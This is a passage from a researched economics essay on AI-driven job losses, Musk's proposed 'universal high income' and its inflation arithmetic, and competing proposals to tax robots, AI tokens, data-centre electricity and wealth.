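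Other risk factors concern AI that achieves too little. SpaceX calls the commercial value of the most advanced models "largely unproven" and isn't sure that adding computing power will keep improving them. Its AI business spent about three dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and lost $6.4 billion. The company also warns that skilled engineers are "likely to remain a limited resource in the foreseeable future", and that it depends heavily on one employee, Musk. Engineers could be scarce for another decade and still become unnecessary by 2045, so the warning doesn't contradict Musk's prediction. But it shows that SpaceX's own plans depend on a good deal of human work.

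Cuban's closing remark about contractual protections turned out to be nearly right, though for reasons unrelated to AI. Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders who want to sue the directors on the company's behalf must together own at least 3% of its shares, worth about $52 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation that Moneywise reported. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions, in which many small investors sue together, and must bring most disputes before a particular Texas court. These rules matter to anyone who hopes to share in the machines' profits by owning stock, because a small shareholder has little power to challenge how Musk divides business among his companies.

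The comparison shows little about robots. Tesla makes Optimus, so warnings about fragile hands, late deliveries or a tax on humanoids would belong in Tesla's annual reports, and their omission from SpaceX's disclosure is unsurprising. SpaceX's omission of office jobs is more significant, because Grok and Macrohard are its own products.

### Cuban's wider view of AI and jobs

Cuban doesn't expect humanoid robots to succeed. According to Webull's *Mark Cuban Predicts Humanoid Robots Will Flop*, he thinks they will be "great novelties" that fetch a beer or fold clothes, and that robots built for one kind of job will win. Like Rodney Brooks, he cites dexterity as one reason. The four-year plan in his parody is therefore a caricature of what Musk's companies might promise, though it is easy to misread as Cuban's own forecast that humanoids will take over by 2030.

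Cuban also doubts that software will cause rapid job losses. In February 2026, the investors Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya said on the *All-In* podcast that some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were costing more than $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year, as much as many skilled employees earn. Fortune (2026) reported that Cuban called this the "smartest counter" he had seen to predictions that AI would soon replace large numbers of workers. He argued that companies still had to show that the savings were worth the price. He also argued that people are much better than agents at foreseeing the consequences of what they do.

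The cost argument is sound but may not last. If the daily cost of an agent fell as fast as token prices did in Ramp's figures, $110,000 would become about $27,000 after one year and $7,000 after two. But agents tend to use more tokens as people give them longer tasks, so the cost would probably fall more slowly. Cuban limited the point to the short term. His argument about judgement could hold longer, particularly in jobs where a mistake is expensive and someone has to answer for it.

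Cuban's proposals for AI are clearer in his other remarks than in the parody. In June, in an argument with the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna over taxing the rich, he said governments should treat AI as a public investment. They could use it to cut their running costs, spend more of the money they collect on people who need support, and bring in new graduates to modernise public agencies, according to Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Fires Back At Ro Khanna On AI*. Hiring graduates would help some of the young people whose first office jobs AI is most likely to take, but the help would be limited because an agency that uses AI to run more cheaply will usually need fewer staff once it has finished modernising.

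Cuban has also argued that employers should have to offer stock to all their workers the way they offer it to chief executives. When he sold his company Broadcast.com to Yahoo in 1999, more than 90% of its employees became millionaires, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Wants Companies to Share IPO Riches With Workers*. Under such a rule, a warehouse worker replaced by a robot in 2035 would still own part of the company that bought the robot. But most companies' shares never do as well as Broadcast.com's, and the rule would give nothing to people who couldn't get a job in the first place, a group that will keep growing if Musk is right about the machines.

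## April 2026: federal checks and the claim that they would not cause inflation

Less than three weeks after Cuban's parody, Musk proposed a way to pay people a universal high income. Early on 17 April in Washington (late on 16 April in Texas), he posted on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce "goods & services far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

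The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and most early replies were sceptical. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, gave the post some support, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepted that AI would lower prices but objected that large payments would discourage people from working.

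Musk did not say how much people would get, who would qualify, where the money would come from or when the payments would start. He has repeated the idea at least twice without giving these details. In June he wrote, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury", as Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*. In July he told The Economist that the Treasury should "issue people checks".

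An earlier plan for payments did name a source of money. *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) reports that in February 2025 President Trump considered paying out a fifth of the savings made by DOGE, the cost-cutting drive that Musk then led. Households would have received up to $5,000 each if DOGE had saved $2 trillion. The plan never became law.

### Money, output and prices

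Economists have a simple equation for the relationship Musk described, called the quantity equation:

MV = PY

M is the money supply, mainly cash and bank deposits. V is velocity, the average number of times a year that people spend each dollar on newly produced goods and services. P is the price level, an average of all prices, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year. The left side is total spending on new output, and the right side is what sellers receive for it, so the two are always equal. The United States has roughly $23 trillion of money and produces about $32 trillion of output a year, which makes V about 1.4.

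The equation is true by definition, so using it to predict anything requires an assumption about V. If V stays constant, prices depend only on how fast money grows compared with output. If government payments raise the money supply by 50% while output grows by 5%, prices rise to 1.50/1.05 times their old level, an increase of about 43%. With the same increase in money, prices don't change if output grows by 50%, and they fall by 25% if output doubles.

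Musk's claim therefore follows from his premise. An economist at the Henry George School of Social Science grants in *WHAT WOULD HENRY GEORGE SAY?* that the claim has some merit in theory. But the premise that output will grow that fast, and soon enough, is doubtful.

Musk has been less careful with the arithmetic when speaking. On Nikhil Kamath's podcast in November 2025, he compared the growth of output with federal deficits of about $2 trillion a year, which he treated as new money, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve*. But most of a deficit isn't new money. When a pension fund buys a government bond, it pays with dollars that already exist, and the government spends them. The money supply grows if a commercial bank or the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys the bond instead. The checks Musk proposes can therefore add a lot to the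 money supply or nothing at all, depending on how the government finances them.

Velocity can also change. The US money supply grew by 26% in the year to February 2021, during the pandemic, but inflation didn't peak until June 2022, at 9.1%, according to Political Emails' *Musk has identified the right problem, but can he help fix it?*. Velocity fell when many households saved their relief payments, then recovered when they spent them. A government that began paying a universal high income might see little inflation for a year and wrongly conclude that Musk was right about inflation.

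Critics of the post often cite the pandemic as proof that sending people money causes inflation. Musk can reasonably reply that money grew much faster than output then because businesses had closed and supply chains had broken down, whereas he predicts that output will grow faster than money. The pandemic does show that inflation could follow if the payments came before the robots.

### If the payments come first

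Musk proposed the payments as a remedy for unemployment, and AI could cause unemployment well before it makes the economy much larger. Suppose a bank replaces 100 clerks, each earning $60,000, with software that does the same work. Output stays the same, but the bank's profits rise by $6 million a year. If the government creates $6 million to replace the clerks' wages, the clerks can spend as much as before and the bank's shareholders can spend more. Prices rise because there are no more goods to buy than before.

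The government could avoid this by taxing the bank's extra $6 million and giving it to the clerks. That would need no new money, and total spending would stay about the same. Musk's argument about the money supply would then hardly matter, but the government would need a tax that the bank couldn't easily avoid, or part ownership of companies like it.

Karl Widerquist, who has argued for basic income for decades, thinks taxes would be necessary. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls Musk's claim about inflation possible but "wishful thinking", because a government can't count on output growing faster than the money supply every year. He expects the people who gain from the payments to spend more, so the government would have to tax wealthier people enough to make them spend less.

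Even a payment funded entirely by taxes could push prices up a little. If the government takes $100 from someone who would have saved half of it and gives it to someone who spends it all, total spending rises by $50. In the quantity equation, V goes up although M hasn't changed. Such effects would be tiny in an economy growing by 26% a year, the rate needed for the tenfold growth in ten years that Musk predicted in March, but people would need the payments in slow years as well.

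### Stable averages and rising rents

P is an average, so it can stay the same while some prices rise and others fall. Suppose people on average spend half their money on things robots make cheaper, such as clothes and furniture, and half on rent and care. If prices in the first group fall by 30% and prices in the second rise by 30%, the average doesn't change, and Musk's claim that there would be no inflation is correct. But a pensioner who spends 70% of her money on rent and care needs 12% more money to live as she did before.

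In Davis's *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way To Deal With Unemployment'* (2026), the economist Mariano Torres objects that housing and healthcare take up much of household budgets and their supply can't easily grow, so extra income pushes up their prices. Davis points out that American home prices rose by 38% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2022. Relief payments were only part of the reason, since mortgage rates were also unusually low.

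The entrepreneur Pratyush Rai made a similar point in a reply to Musk, writing that "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle". Musk told another sceptic that everyone could have a penthouse because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026). Robots could build everyone a large flat, but Manhattan has room for only a limited number of top-floor flats.

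Care is different because its price depends on whether machines can do the work. A nursing aide who receives $50,000 a year without working will probably want much more than today's wage to lift patients at night. Care homes would then have to raise pay and fees. If robots could do the lifting safely, the aide's wage would matter less and the price of care could fall. Torres's objection therefore holds for care until robots can do such work, and his point about housing would still apply to land after that.

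Peter C. Earle, in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, objects more broadly to treating inflation as a ratio of total output to total money. He argues that new money reaches particular people first, and what they buy determines which prices rise. The ratio does leave this out, but it can still be a good guide to how much prices rise on average, which is what Musk's post was about.

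For someone living on the payment, the prices of particular necessities matter more than overall inflation. If Congress raised the payment to keep up with rents, tenants could offer more for the same flats and landlords would receive part of the increase. A universal high income might therefore need a great deal of new housing to keep its buying power, especially in cities where planning rules now prevent construction.

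### Falling prices and the Federal Reserve

Musk thinks falling prices are the bigger danger. In a follow-up to the April post, he wrote that if AI and robots increase output, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. He probably meant deflation, in which prices fall. During disinflation, prices still rise, but more slowly, say by 1% a year instead of 4%.

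Most of the forecasters whom Pringle (2025) discusses in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* expect AI to slow inflation at most, partly because a central bank would try to stop prices from falling. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation a year. If output grew by 20% in a year with no new money and constant velocity, prices would fall by about 17%. For prices to rise by 2% instead, the money supply would have to grow by about 22%, or $5.1 trillion, which is about $15,000 for every person in the United States.

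The best argument for Musk's proposal is that if the Fed had to create trillions of dollars anyway, sending them to everyone would spread the benefit far more evenly than its usual methods do. Economists call such payments "helicopter money". The Fed usually eases policy by cutting interest rates, and in a severe slump by buying bonds, which pushes up asset prices and helps people who already own assets. Congress would have to approve the payments and the Fed would have to agree to finance them, because the Treasury can't create trillions of dollars on its own.

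Conversely, if the payments arrived before the extra output and pushed up inflation, the Fed would raise interest rates. Companies that needed to borrow and people with variable-rate loans would then bear part of the cost of the payments. Higher rates could also slow the construction of the robot factories and data centres that the plan depends on.

Whether falling prices are dangerous depends on why they fall. In *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, elsiejang1 explains the economist George Selgin's distinction between two kinds of deflation. In a slump, people stop buying, so companies cut prices and lay off workers. But prices can also fall because companies have learned to produce more with the same resources, which can leave everyone better off. Selgin thinks the ideal inflation rate can be below zero when this happens. The deflation Musk predicts would be mostly of this second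 kind, unless people who had lost their jobs also stopped buying.

Sridhar Vembu, of the Indian software company Zoho, argues that falling prices would make the payments unnecessary. He says in Business Today's *AI impact* (2026) that companies in a competitive market would have to pass their lower costs on to customers, so governments would only need to enforce their existing laws against monopolies. He would also reconsider copyright, which he regards as a monopoly granted by the government.

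If a monopoly sells a product for $100 that costs $10 to make, a government payment lets more people buy it, but $90 of each sale goes to the owner. With enough competitors, the price would fall towards $10, and a much smaller payment would buy the same thing. But a person with no income couldn't pay even $10, so Musk could still argue that the payments are needed. Vembu's remedy would be enough only if people could still earn something, which he expects them to do in farming, teaching, nursing and religious work.

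Deflation of either kind makes debts harder to repay, but Musk told Kamath that it would bring interest rates down to zero and make the US government's debt, which is more than $38 trillion, "a smaller problem".

Lower interest rates would help, since the government paid $1.22 trillion in interest in fiscal year 2025. But under the quantity equation, if the money supply and velocity don't change, the dollar value of output stays at $32 trillion a year no matter how many goods the robots make. Tax revenue in dollars wouldn't grow much either, so the debt would be as large as before relative to output and revenue. AI could shrink the debt relative to the economy only if total spending in dollars also grew, and then prices would fall less or not at all.

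### The cost of $12,000, $50,000 and $100,000

The table compares three possible payments. It assumes 340 million recipients, a GDP of $32 trillion, annual federal revenue of $5.5 trillion and a money supply of $23 trillion, all in round figures for 2026. The last column shows how much output would have to grow in the first year to keep prices stable if the government funded the payments entirely with new money and the velocity of money didn't change.

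| Payment per person a year | Total cost a year | Share of GDP | Share of federal revenue | Output growth needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $4.1 trillion | 13% | 74% | 18% |
| $50,000 | $17 trillion | 53% | 309% | 74% |
| $100,000 | $34 trillion | 106% | 618% | 148% |

At $100,000 a person, the payments would cost more than the United States now produces. In *Debatable* (2026), Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a slightly lower cost for the smallest payment, $1,000 a month for every American. He estimates $3.7 trillion a year, or half the federal budget, which implies about 308 million recipients.

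To cover the payments without reducing anyone else's income, output would have to grow by the same share of GDP. If all the growth went into the payments, this would take about 5 years for $12,000, 17 years for $50,000 and 29 years for $100,000 at 2.5% growth a year. With Musk's 26% growth, the $100,000 payment would take a little over three years.

New money could pay for very little of this at ordinary growth rates. If output grew by 2.5%, the money supply could grow by about $575 billion without raising prices, or $1,700 a person. Less than that would be available for the checks, because banks usually create a lot of new money by lending.

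Musk's tenfold growth would change the result, but the payments would still have to start small. Ten years of $50,000 payments would increase the money supply from $23 trillion to $193 trillion, or 8.4 times, which is less than the tenfold growth in output. But in the first year money would grow by 74% and output by only 26%, so prices would rise by about 38%. To keep prices stable every year, the government could pay about $17,500 a person in the first year and increase the payment as the economy grew, to nearly $140,000 in the tenth. Musk's argument therefore supports a payment that rises with output, which would give people the least money during the transition, when many of them would need it most.

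Taxes could finance a larger payment from the start, and the burden would be smaller than the total cost suggests. Suppose one person earns nothing, another earns $40,000 and a third earns $140,000. The government gives each of them $12,000 and pays for it with a 20% tax on earnings. It collects and sends out $36,000, but the person on $40,000 pays $8,000 and gets $12,000 back, while the person on $140,000 pays $28,000 and also gets $12,000. After taxes and payments, the highest earner has lost $16,000 to the other two, which is less than half the total cost.

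Widerquist seems to count the cost this way. He cites his study with the economist Jack Rossbach, which found that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. Sending everyone a poverty-line income would cost several times that before taxes. He thinks 9% of GDP could now pay for "a pretty high UBI" and considers Musk's universal high income to be the same thing under a new name. Widerquist's figures suggest that a basic income is affordable well before robots make work optional, but not one of $100,000 a person, because taxes can only redistribute what the economy produces.

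Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, predicted that a universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". In his fullest reply, quoted by Business Today (2026), he accused Musk of assuming that there is a fixed number of jobs and a fixed set of things people want. By that logic, he wrote, there should be no jobs or inflation in the 21st century, because people already have more than the wealthiest person in 1800 could have imagined.

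History so far supports Sanyal's argument about jobs, though past machines always left many tasks that only people could do. His argument about inflation is weaker. However much people want, they can spend only the money they have or can borrow. If output grows faster than money, prices can fall while people's wants keep growing. American prices fell between 1873 and 1896, for example, even though people still wanted more.

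His warning about bankruptcy is right if a government starts payments too early. An explainer in Business Today interprets him this way, and estimates that paying every Indian even 7,500 rupees a year (less than $100) would cost nearly ten times the country's health budget. The United States borrows in its own currency, so it would be more likely to have high inflation than to default. If the economy grew tenfold, though, paying each person $100,000 would take about 11% of GDP, a smaller share than $12,000 would take today. Musk's plan would then be affordable, provided the government could collect the taxes.

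### Prices in autumn 2026

So far, AI seems to be pushing American prices up. Analysts estimate that consumer prices rose by about 4% in the year to October 2026 (Rainey, *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing*, 2026). Much of the rise has nothing to do with AI. Petrol cost about a dollar a gallon more than when the United States went to war with Iran, and housing accounted for more than 30% of October's increase (Inquisitr, *U.S. consumer prices rise 0.4%, above economists' 0.3% forecast*, 2026).

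AI's effect on prices is clearest in computers. Levin's *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026) reports that prices for personal computers and related equipment rose by 9.7% in a year because AI companies are buying so much of the world's memory. He quotes Anna Paulson, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, as saying that AI's impact on productivity "remains unclear" but "its effect on prices is not". BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reports that many of her colleagues also blame data centre construction for faster price increases.

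Timing is a problem here too, because companies have to buy chips, power and buildings before AI can produce much with them. In the meantime, they compete with everyone else for those goods. The effect on prices may not last, since new memory factories should open in 2027 and 2028, and Levin expects prices to ease sooner if AI companies cut back. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, predicted before his appointment that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", and he could still be right even if computers stay expensive for a few years.

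But the Fed has to deal with current inflation. It raised interest rates in September, to between 3.75% and 4%, and investors expect another increase in December. If the Treasury had started sending large payments in April, financed with new money, the Fed would probably have had to raise rates further.

In November 2025, when inflation was about 3%, Musk told Kamath that output would grow faster than the money supply in "three years or less", so his claim can be tested by November 2028.

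## June 2026: who would own the output, and how it could be taxed

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, a US record. The shares opened at $150, which added about $180 billion to Musk's wealth in one day and took it past $1.1 trillion, according to *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026). That morning Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, cited Musk's views on AI and jobs in a post reproduced in *AI Will Take All Jobs, But Standard of Living Won't Fall* (LampLighter, 2026). She wrote that if AI replaces half of all jobs, a handful of billionaires could end up with the country's wealth, and concluded, "We need to tax AI so Americans share in its growth."

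If machines do the work, the income goes to the machines' owners unless it is redistributed. The wealthiest 10% of Americans hold roughly 87% of stock-market wealth and the bottom half about 1%, according to the Miami Herald's *Mark Cuban doubles down on the stock market and Elon Musk*. Suppose companies replace $1 trillion of wages with machines that cost almost nothing, and the savings go to American shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The top tenth would get about $870 billion and the bottom half about $10 billion, or roughly $60 for each person in the bottom half.

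Musk's fortune is hard to tax because it consists of shares, and he owes no capital gains tax on their rise in value until he sells them. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, so it had no overall profit to tax. Even if the government could take Musk's whole $1.1 trillion fortune and sell it at full price, each American would get a one-time payment of about $3,200. A universal high income would have to come from what the machines produce every year.

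### Why federal revenue depends on wages

The federal government collected $4.485 trillion from October 2025 through July 2026. Based on figures in the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026), 53% of that came from individual income taxes, 34% from payroll taxes (mainly for Social Security and Medicare), and 6.5% from corporate income tax.

Some income tax comes from investments and business profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts labour's share of federal tax revenue at about three-quarters. That is consistent with the *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* from Congress's budget office (CBO, 2026), in which withheld taxes, mostly taken out of pay by employers, made up 67% of receipts from October to April.

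The government collects about $5.5 trillion a year. If total wages fell by one-fifth, it would lose roughly $825 billion of that, or 15%. If wages fell by half, it would lose just over $2 trillion. The losses would be larger if highly paid office workers lost their jobs first, because they pay higher rates of income tax.

The government would recover some of the lost tax, because the wages a company stops paying become taxable profit. Suppose a bank replaces a clerk who earns $60,000. The clerk and the bank together paid about $9,200 in payroll taxes, and the clerk, if single and without children, paid roughly $5,000 in federal income tax, so the government loses about $14,200. The bank saves the salary and its half of the payroll tax, which raises its profit by about $64,600. At the full corporate rate of 21%, it owes about $13,600 on that profit, which reduces the government's loss to about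 $600.

But many large companies pay far less than 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 2.4% for Microsoft. At Microsoft's rate, the bank would owe about $1,600 on its extra profit. If the bank paid $30,000 of its saving to an AI company, it would owe $7,300 even at the full 21% rate, and the AI company might owe nothing. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

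The low rates are partly due to timing. A company that buys $10 million of servers can often deduct the whole cost at once, so it pays less tax now and more later. As long as it spends more on servers every year, it can keep putting off much of the tax.

Congress could fix a good part of this without defining AI in the tax code. The tax research institute ITEP prefers that approach, and proposes ending tax breaks on investment gains that it would want to end even if AI didn't exist. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, also oppose special tax rules for AI, and say the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause". They work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment.

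Higher taxes on the remaining wages couldn't fill the gap for long. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood worked out the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP, in a formula given by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much taxable labour income shrinks as tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the ceiling is 46% of GDP. If the labour share falls to 20%, the ceiling falls to 18%, about what the federal government alone collects today. Reaching that lower ceiling would take a 91% tax on all wages.

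### Robot taxes

A robot tax charges a company for using machines in place of workers, ideally about as much as it would have paid in taxes on the workers. Warren argued for this kind of balance in the essay *Why We Need to Tax AI* (27 May 2026). Companies pay payroll taxes when they employ people and get tax breaks when they buy equipment, so they have a tax reason to replace people even where the machine is no better. Bill Gates has called for taxes on robots and AI tokens for the same reason.

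A government could charge employers a yearly fee for each robot, bill them when they lay people off because of automation, or stop them deducting the cost of the machines from their profits. The hard part is deciding what counts as a robot, since dishwashers and spreadsheets also replace labour. If the law covered only machines with arms, companies would buy more software. If it covered only layoffs, a retailer could avoid the charge by closing an old warehouse slowly, as people retired, and building an automated one elsewhere. It could also import goods from an automated factory abroad.

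How much a robot tax would affect investment depends on how much cheaper the robot is than the worker. Take a warehouse worker who earns $60,000 a year and costs the company about $194,000 over three years. Tesla's Optimus, at the $20,000 price Musk hopes for, might do the same job for those three years. A tax equal to the worker's payroll taxes would more than double the robot's cost, to about $47,500 before electricity and repairs. The company would still buy the robot, and the government would collect $27,500.

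If the robot instead costs $180,000 over the three years, the same tax raises the total to $207,500, so the company keeps the worker. The tax has saved a job but raised no money from the robot. For any one job, a robot tax can either protect the worker or bring in revenue, and as robots get cheaper it will increasingly bring in revenue. In the early years, when robots are expensive, the tax could slow sales enough to delay the growth in robot numbers that Musk's forecast needs.

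### Economists' models for and against

The traditional argument against a robot tax is that governments should tax what people consume, not what companies use to produce it. Suppose a bakery can make bread more cheaply with an oven that loads itself. A tax on the oven may push the bakery back to the slower method, and the country ends up with less bread. A tax on bread raises money without affecting how the bakery makes it. The government can then use the money to help the bakers who lost their jobs.

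The argument assumes that the government can find those bakers and compensate them well. Where it can't, a small robot tax may be worth the waste, because it supports the wages of people whom machines would replace. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best rate at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) covers older models with mixed results. In one, a robot tax reduces inequality but makes the economy less efficient. In another, it increases capital per person in the long run, which can happen if people save mostly from their wages, since higher wages then fund more investment.

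In a 2022 model by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, the best robot tax falls to zero over time. The tax protects older workers, who trained for their jobs before they knew about the robots, until they retire. Younger people can see what is coming and choose other occupations. But if Musk is right that machines will do nearly everything, they will have no safe occupation to choose, and this reason for ending the tax no longer applies.

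In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model when a government should start taxing AI. In their model, it should start when people who do cognitive work begin to consider manual jobs, for instance when a translator would be better off laying floors. The economy may reach that point once AI can replace people across enough office tasks. This depends little on Optimus, and slow progress on robot hands would keep manual jobs available to translators for longer.

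The best argument for a much larger tax is in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a model in which companies that replace their workers also lose customers. Each company gets the full saving from its own layoffs, but the loss of sales falls on the whole industry. The tax that corrects this is

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

N is the number of companies, w is the wage, η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover, and λ is the share of their income that they spend on the industry's products. Suppose ten companies each pay workers $50,000, and displaced workers recover half their wages and spend 40% of their income on the industry's products. Each layoff then costs the industry $10,000 in sales, but the company responsible loses only $1,000 of that. A company that saves $5,000 from a layoff will therefore go ahead, even though it leaves the ten companies together $5,000 worse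 off. A tax of $9,000 per replaced worker would stop layoffs that save less than $10,000 but allow those that save more.

That is 18% of the wage, far above the few per cent in Costinot and Werning's estimate. The result relies on λ being large. It usually isn't large for a single industry, since bank clerks, for example, spend little of their pay on banking. It is close to one for the economy as a whole, but there shareholders' spending replaces part of what workers no longer spend, and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates to support demand. So 18% is probably too high for most industries in normal times. It looks more reasonable for an economy where wages fall everywhere at once and the people who own the machines save most of their income.

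### Token taxes

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models. Irwin and colleagues define it as a percentage that the AI company adds to the customer's bill and passes on to the government. At a rate of 10%, a customer who uses $1 worth of tokens pays another 10 cents. Because the tax applies in the country where the customer is, AI companies couldn't avoid it by moving their servers abroad, and countries without AI companies would also get revenue.

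The proposed tax would apply only to final use, so that it doesn't discourage companies from investing in AI. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax, but an insurer that replaced its claims staff with a chatbot would not. This follows the bakery argument, but it gives up the usual aim of a robot tax, which is to tax the machine like the worker.

A provider could cheat by reporting the lowest possible token count, since the same sentence can be split into tokens in more than one valid way. It could also hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning, which the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts, with standard rates for each type of model as a fallback. They concede that nobody has yet solved either problem, so for now inspectors would need access to the models themselves. The simplest way to avoid the tax is to download a free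 model and run it on one's own computers, where there is no bill to add a percentage to. To catch this, governments would have to track who owns advanced chips.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between who pays an AI tax and who bears its cost. An AI company may pay the tax but pass the cost on to its customers. Suppose an AI service costs $100 a day, the tax is $10, and a person would do the same work for $102. The company can raise its price by only about $2 before customers go back to hiring people, so it has to absorb the other $8. If the person costs $300, the company can pass on all $10. As AI gets cheaper relative to human workers, customers will probably bear more of the tax.

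Democrats in the House of Representatives have proposed a broader version. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 6 August, would tax a large AI company at 2% of the value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more. The rates would rise when unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, goes above 5%, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. A company that sells $10 billion of AI services and processes $12 billion worth of tokens would owe $300 million. If free users brought its tokens up to $20 billion, it would owe $400 million, so giving the service away wouldn't avoid the tax.

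The bill also covers free models. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company that runs the model has to pay if it uses it to cut workforce costs. That will be difficult to enforce. A law firm that stops hiring trainees can say it uses the model to serve clients faster, and it may be doing that as well as cutting costs.

The table shows how much such a tax would raise from the *All-In* investors' AI agent, now and after another 75% fall in token prices. The agent costs $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year, which buys 120 million tokens a day at Ramp's price of $2.50 per million. Payroll taxes on a $110,000 salary come to $16,830.

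| | Agent at $110,000 a year | Agent at $27,500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at 3%, the starting rate on revenue in Casar's bill | $3,300 | $825 |
| Tax at 10% | $11,000 | $2,750 |
| Rate needed to raise $16,830 | 15.3% | 61% |

The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his company would be willing to pay the 10% rate, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Even that rate replaces only about two-thirds of the employee's payroll taxes and none of the income tax.

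The second column shows the bigger problem. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computation because a more efficient model does the same work with less computing but may use as many tokens. But they also set the tax as a percentage of the price, so the tax per token shrinks whenever tokens get cheaper. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would raise low prices by a much larger percentage. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 20% to a price of $2.50, but 500% to a price of 10 cents.

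More use could make up for lower prices, as it has so far for many AI companies. If companies spent the whole $22.7 trillion a year that SpaceX sees as the potential market for business AI, and the United States could tax every dollar at 3%, the tax would raise about $680 billion. That is less than the $825 billion the government would lose if wages fell by a fifth, and a third of what it would lose if they fell by half. A tax of 2% or 3% could pay for retraining or a large jobs programme, but it couldn't replace taxes on wages.

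### Taxing consumption and electricity

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. If AI companies compete hard and cut their prices, the gains go to customers, and a sales tax reaches those gains when customers spend the money they have saved. The tax applies whether a person, a robot or a free model on someone's own computer did the work. Poor people spend more of their income than rich people do, so the tax takes a larger share of their income. The government can offset that by sending some of the revenue back as equal payments.

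A consumption tax would work less well if Musk's fast-growth scenario came true, because robots that build other robots use steel, chips and electricity without anyone consuming anything. If half the economy's output went into more machines, the tax would not cover that half. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which AI produces and uses most resources, and governments have to decide how much of the machine capital to take each year. Taking too much would slow growth, but taking too little would leave people with a very small share of it.

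Warren starts with an excise tax on the electricity that AI data centres use, which meters already measure. The tax would reach a company that runs its own models, as long as it does so in a taxed data centre, and it would encourage companies to save power. But revenue would fall as chips became more efficient, and AI companies could avoid the tax by building abroad. SpaceX also hopes to put data centres in orbit, where they would escape the tax unless Congress extended it to satellites.

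She also wants higher taxes on corporations and investment gains, and a wealth tax. The wealth tax bill she reintroduced in March would tax fortunes above $50 million, which 260,000 Americans have, at 2% a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren*. The rate rises to 3% above $1 billion, so Musk would owe about $33 billion a year on $1.1 trillion, or $97 for each American. The tax would apply while SpaceX was still losing money, unlike a tax on profits or sales.

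Warren and Casar would use taxes on machines to keep people in paid work, whereas Musk predicts that work will become optional. Warren wants to guarantee that every American can have a good job, along with universal health care and free education. Casar would create a Work Protection Administration to fund jobs in areas such as housing and child care. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he called for mass employment as the response to unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. Someone who preferred not to work would gain much less from these plans than from Musk's checks.

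### Amodei's income support and Altman's shares

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is closer to Musk on what people should receive and more specific about who should pay. In an essay that Knight quotes, he expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, and he suggests paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He has also floated a 3% tax on revenue from AI models and, Osmonbekov reports, admitted that this was against his own economic interest.

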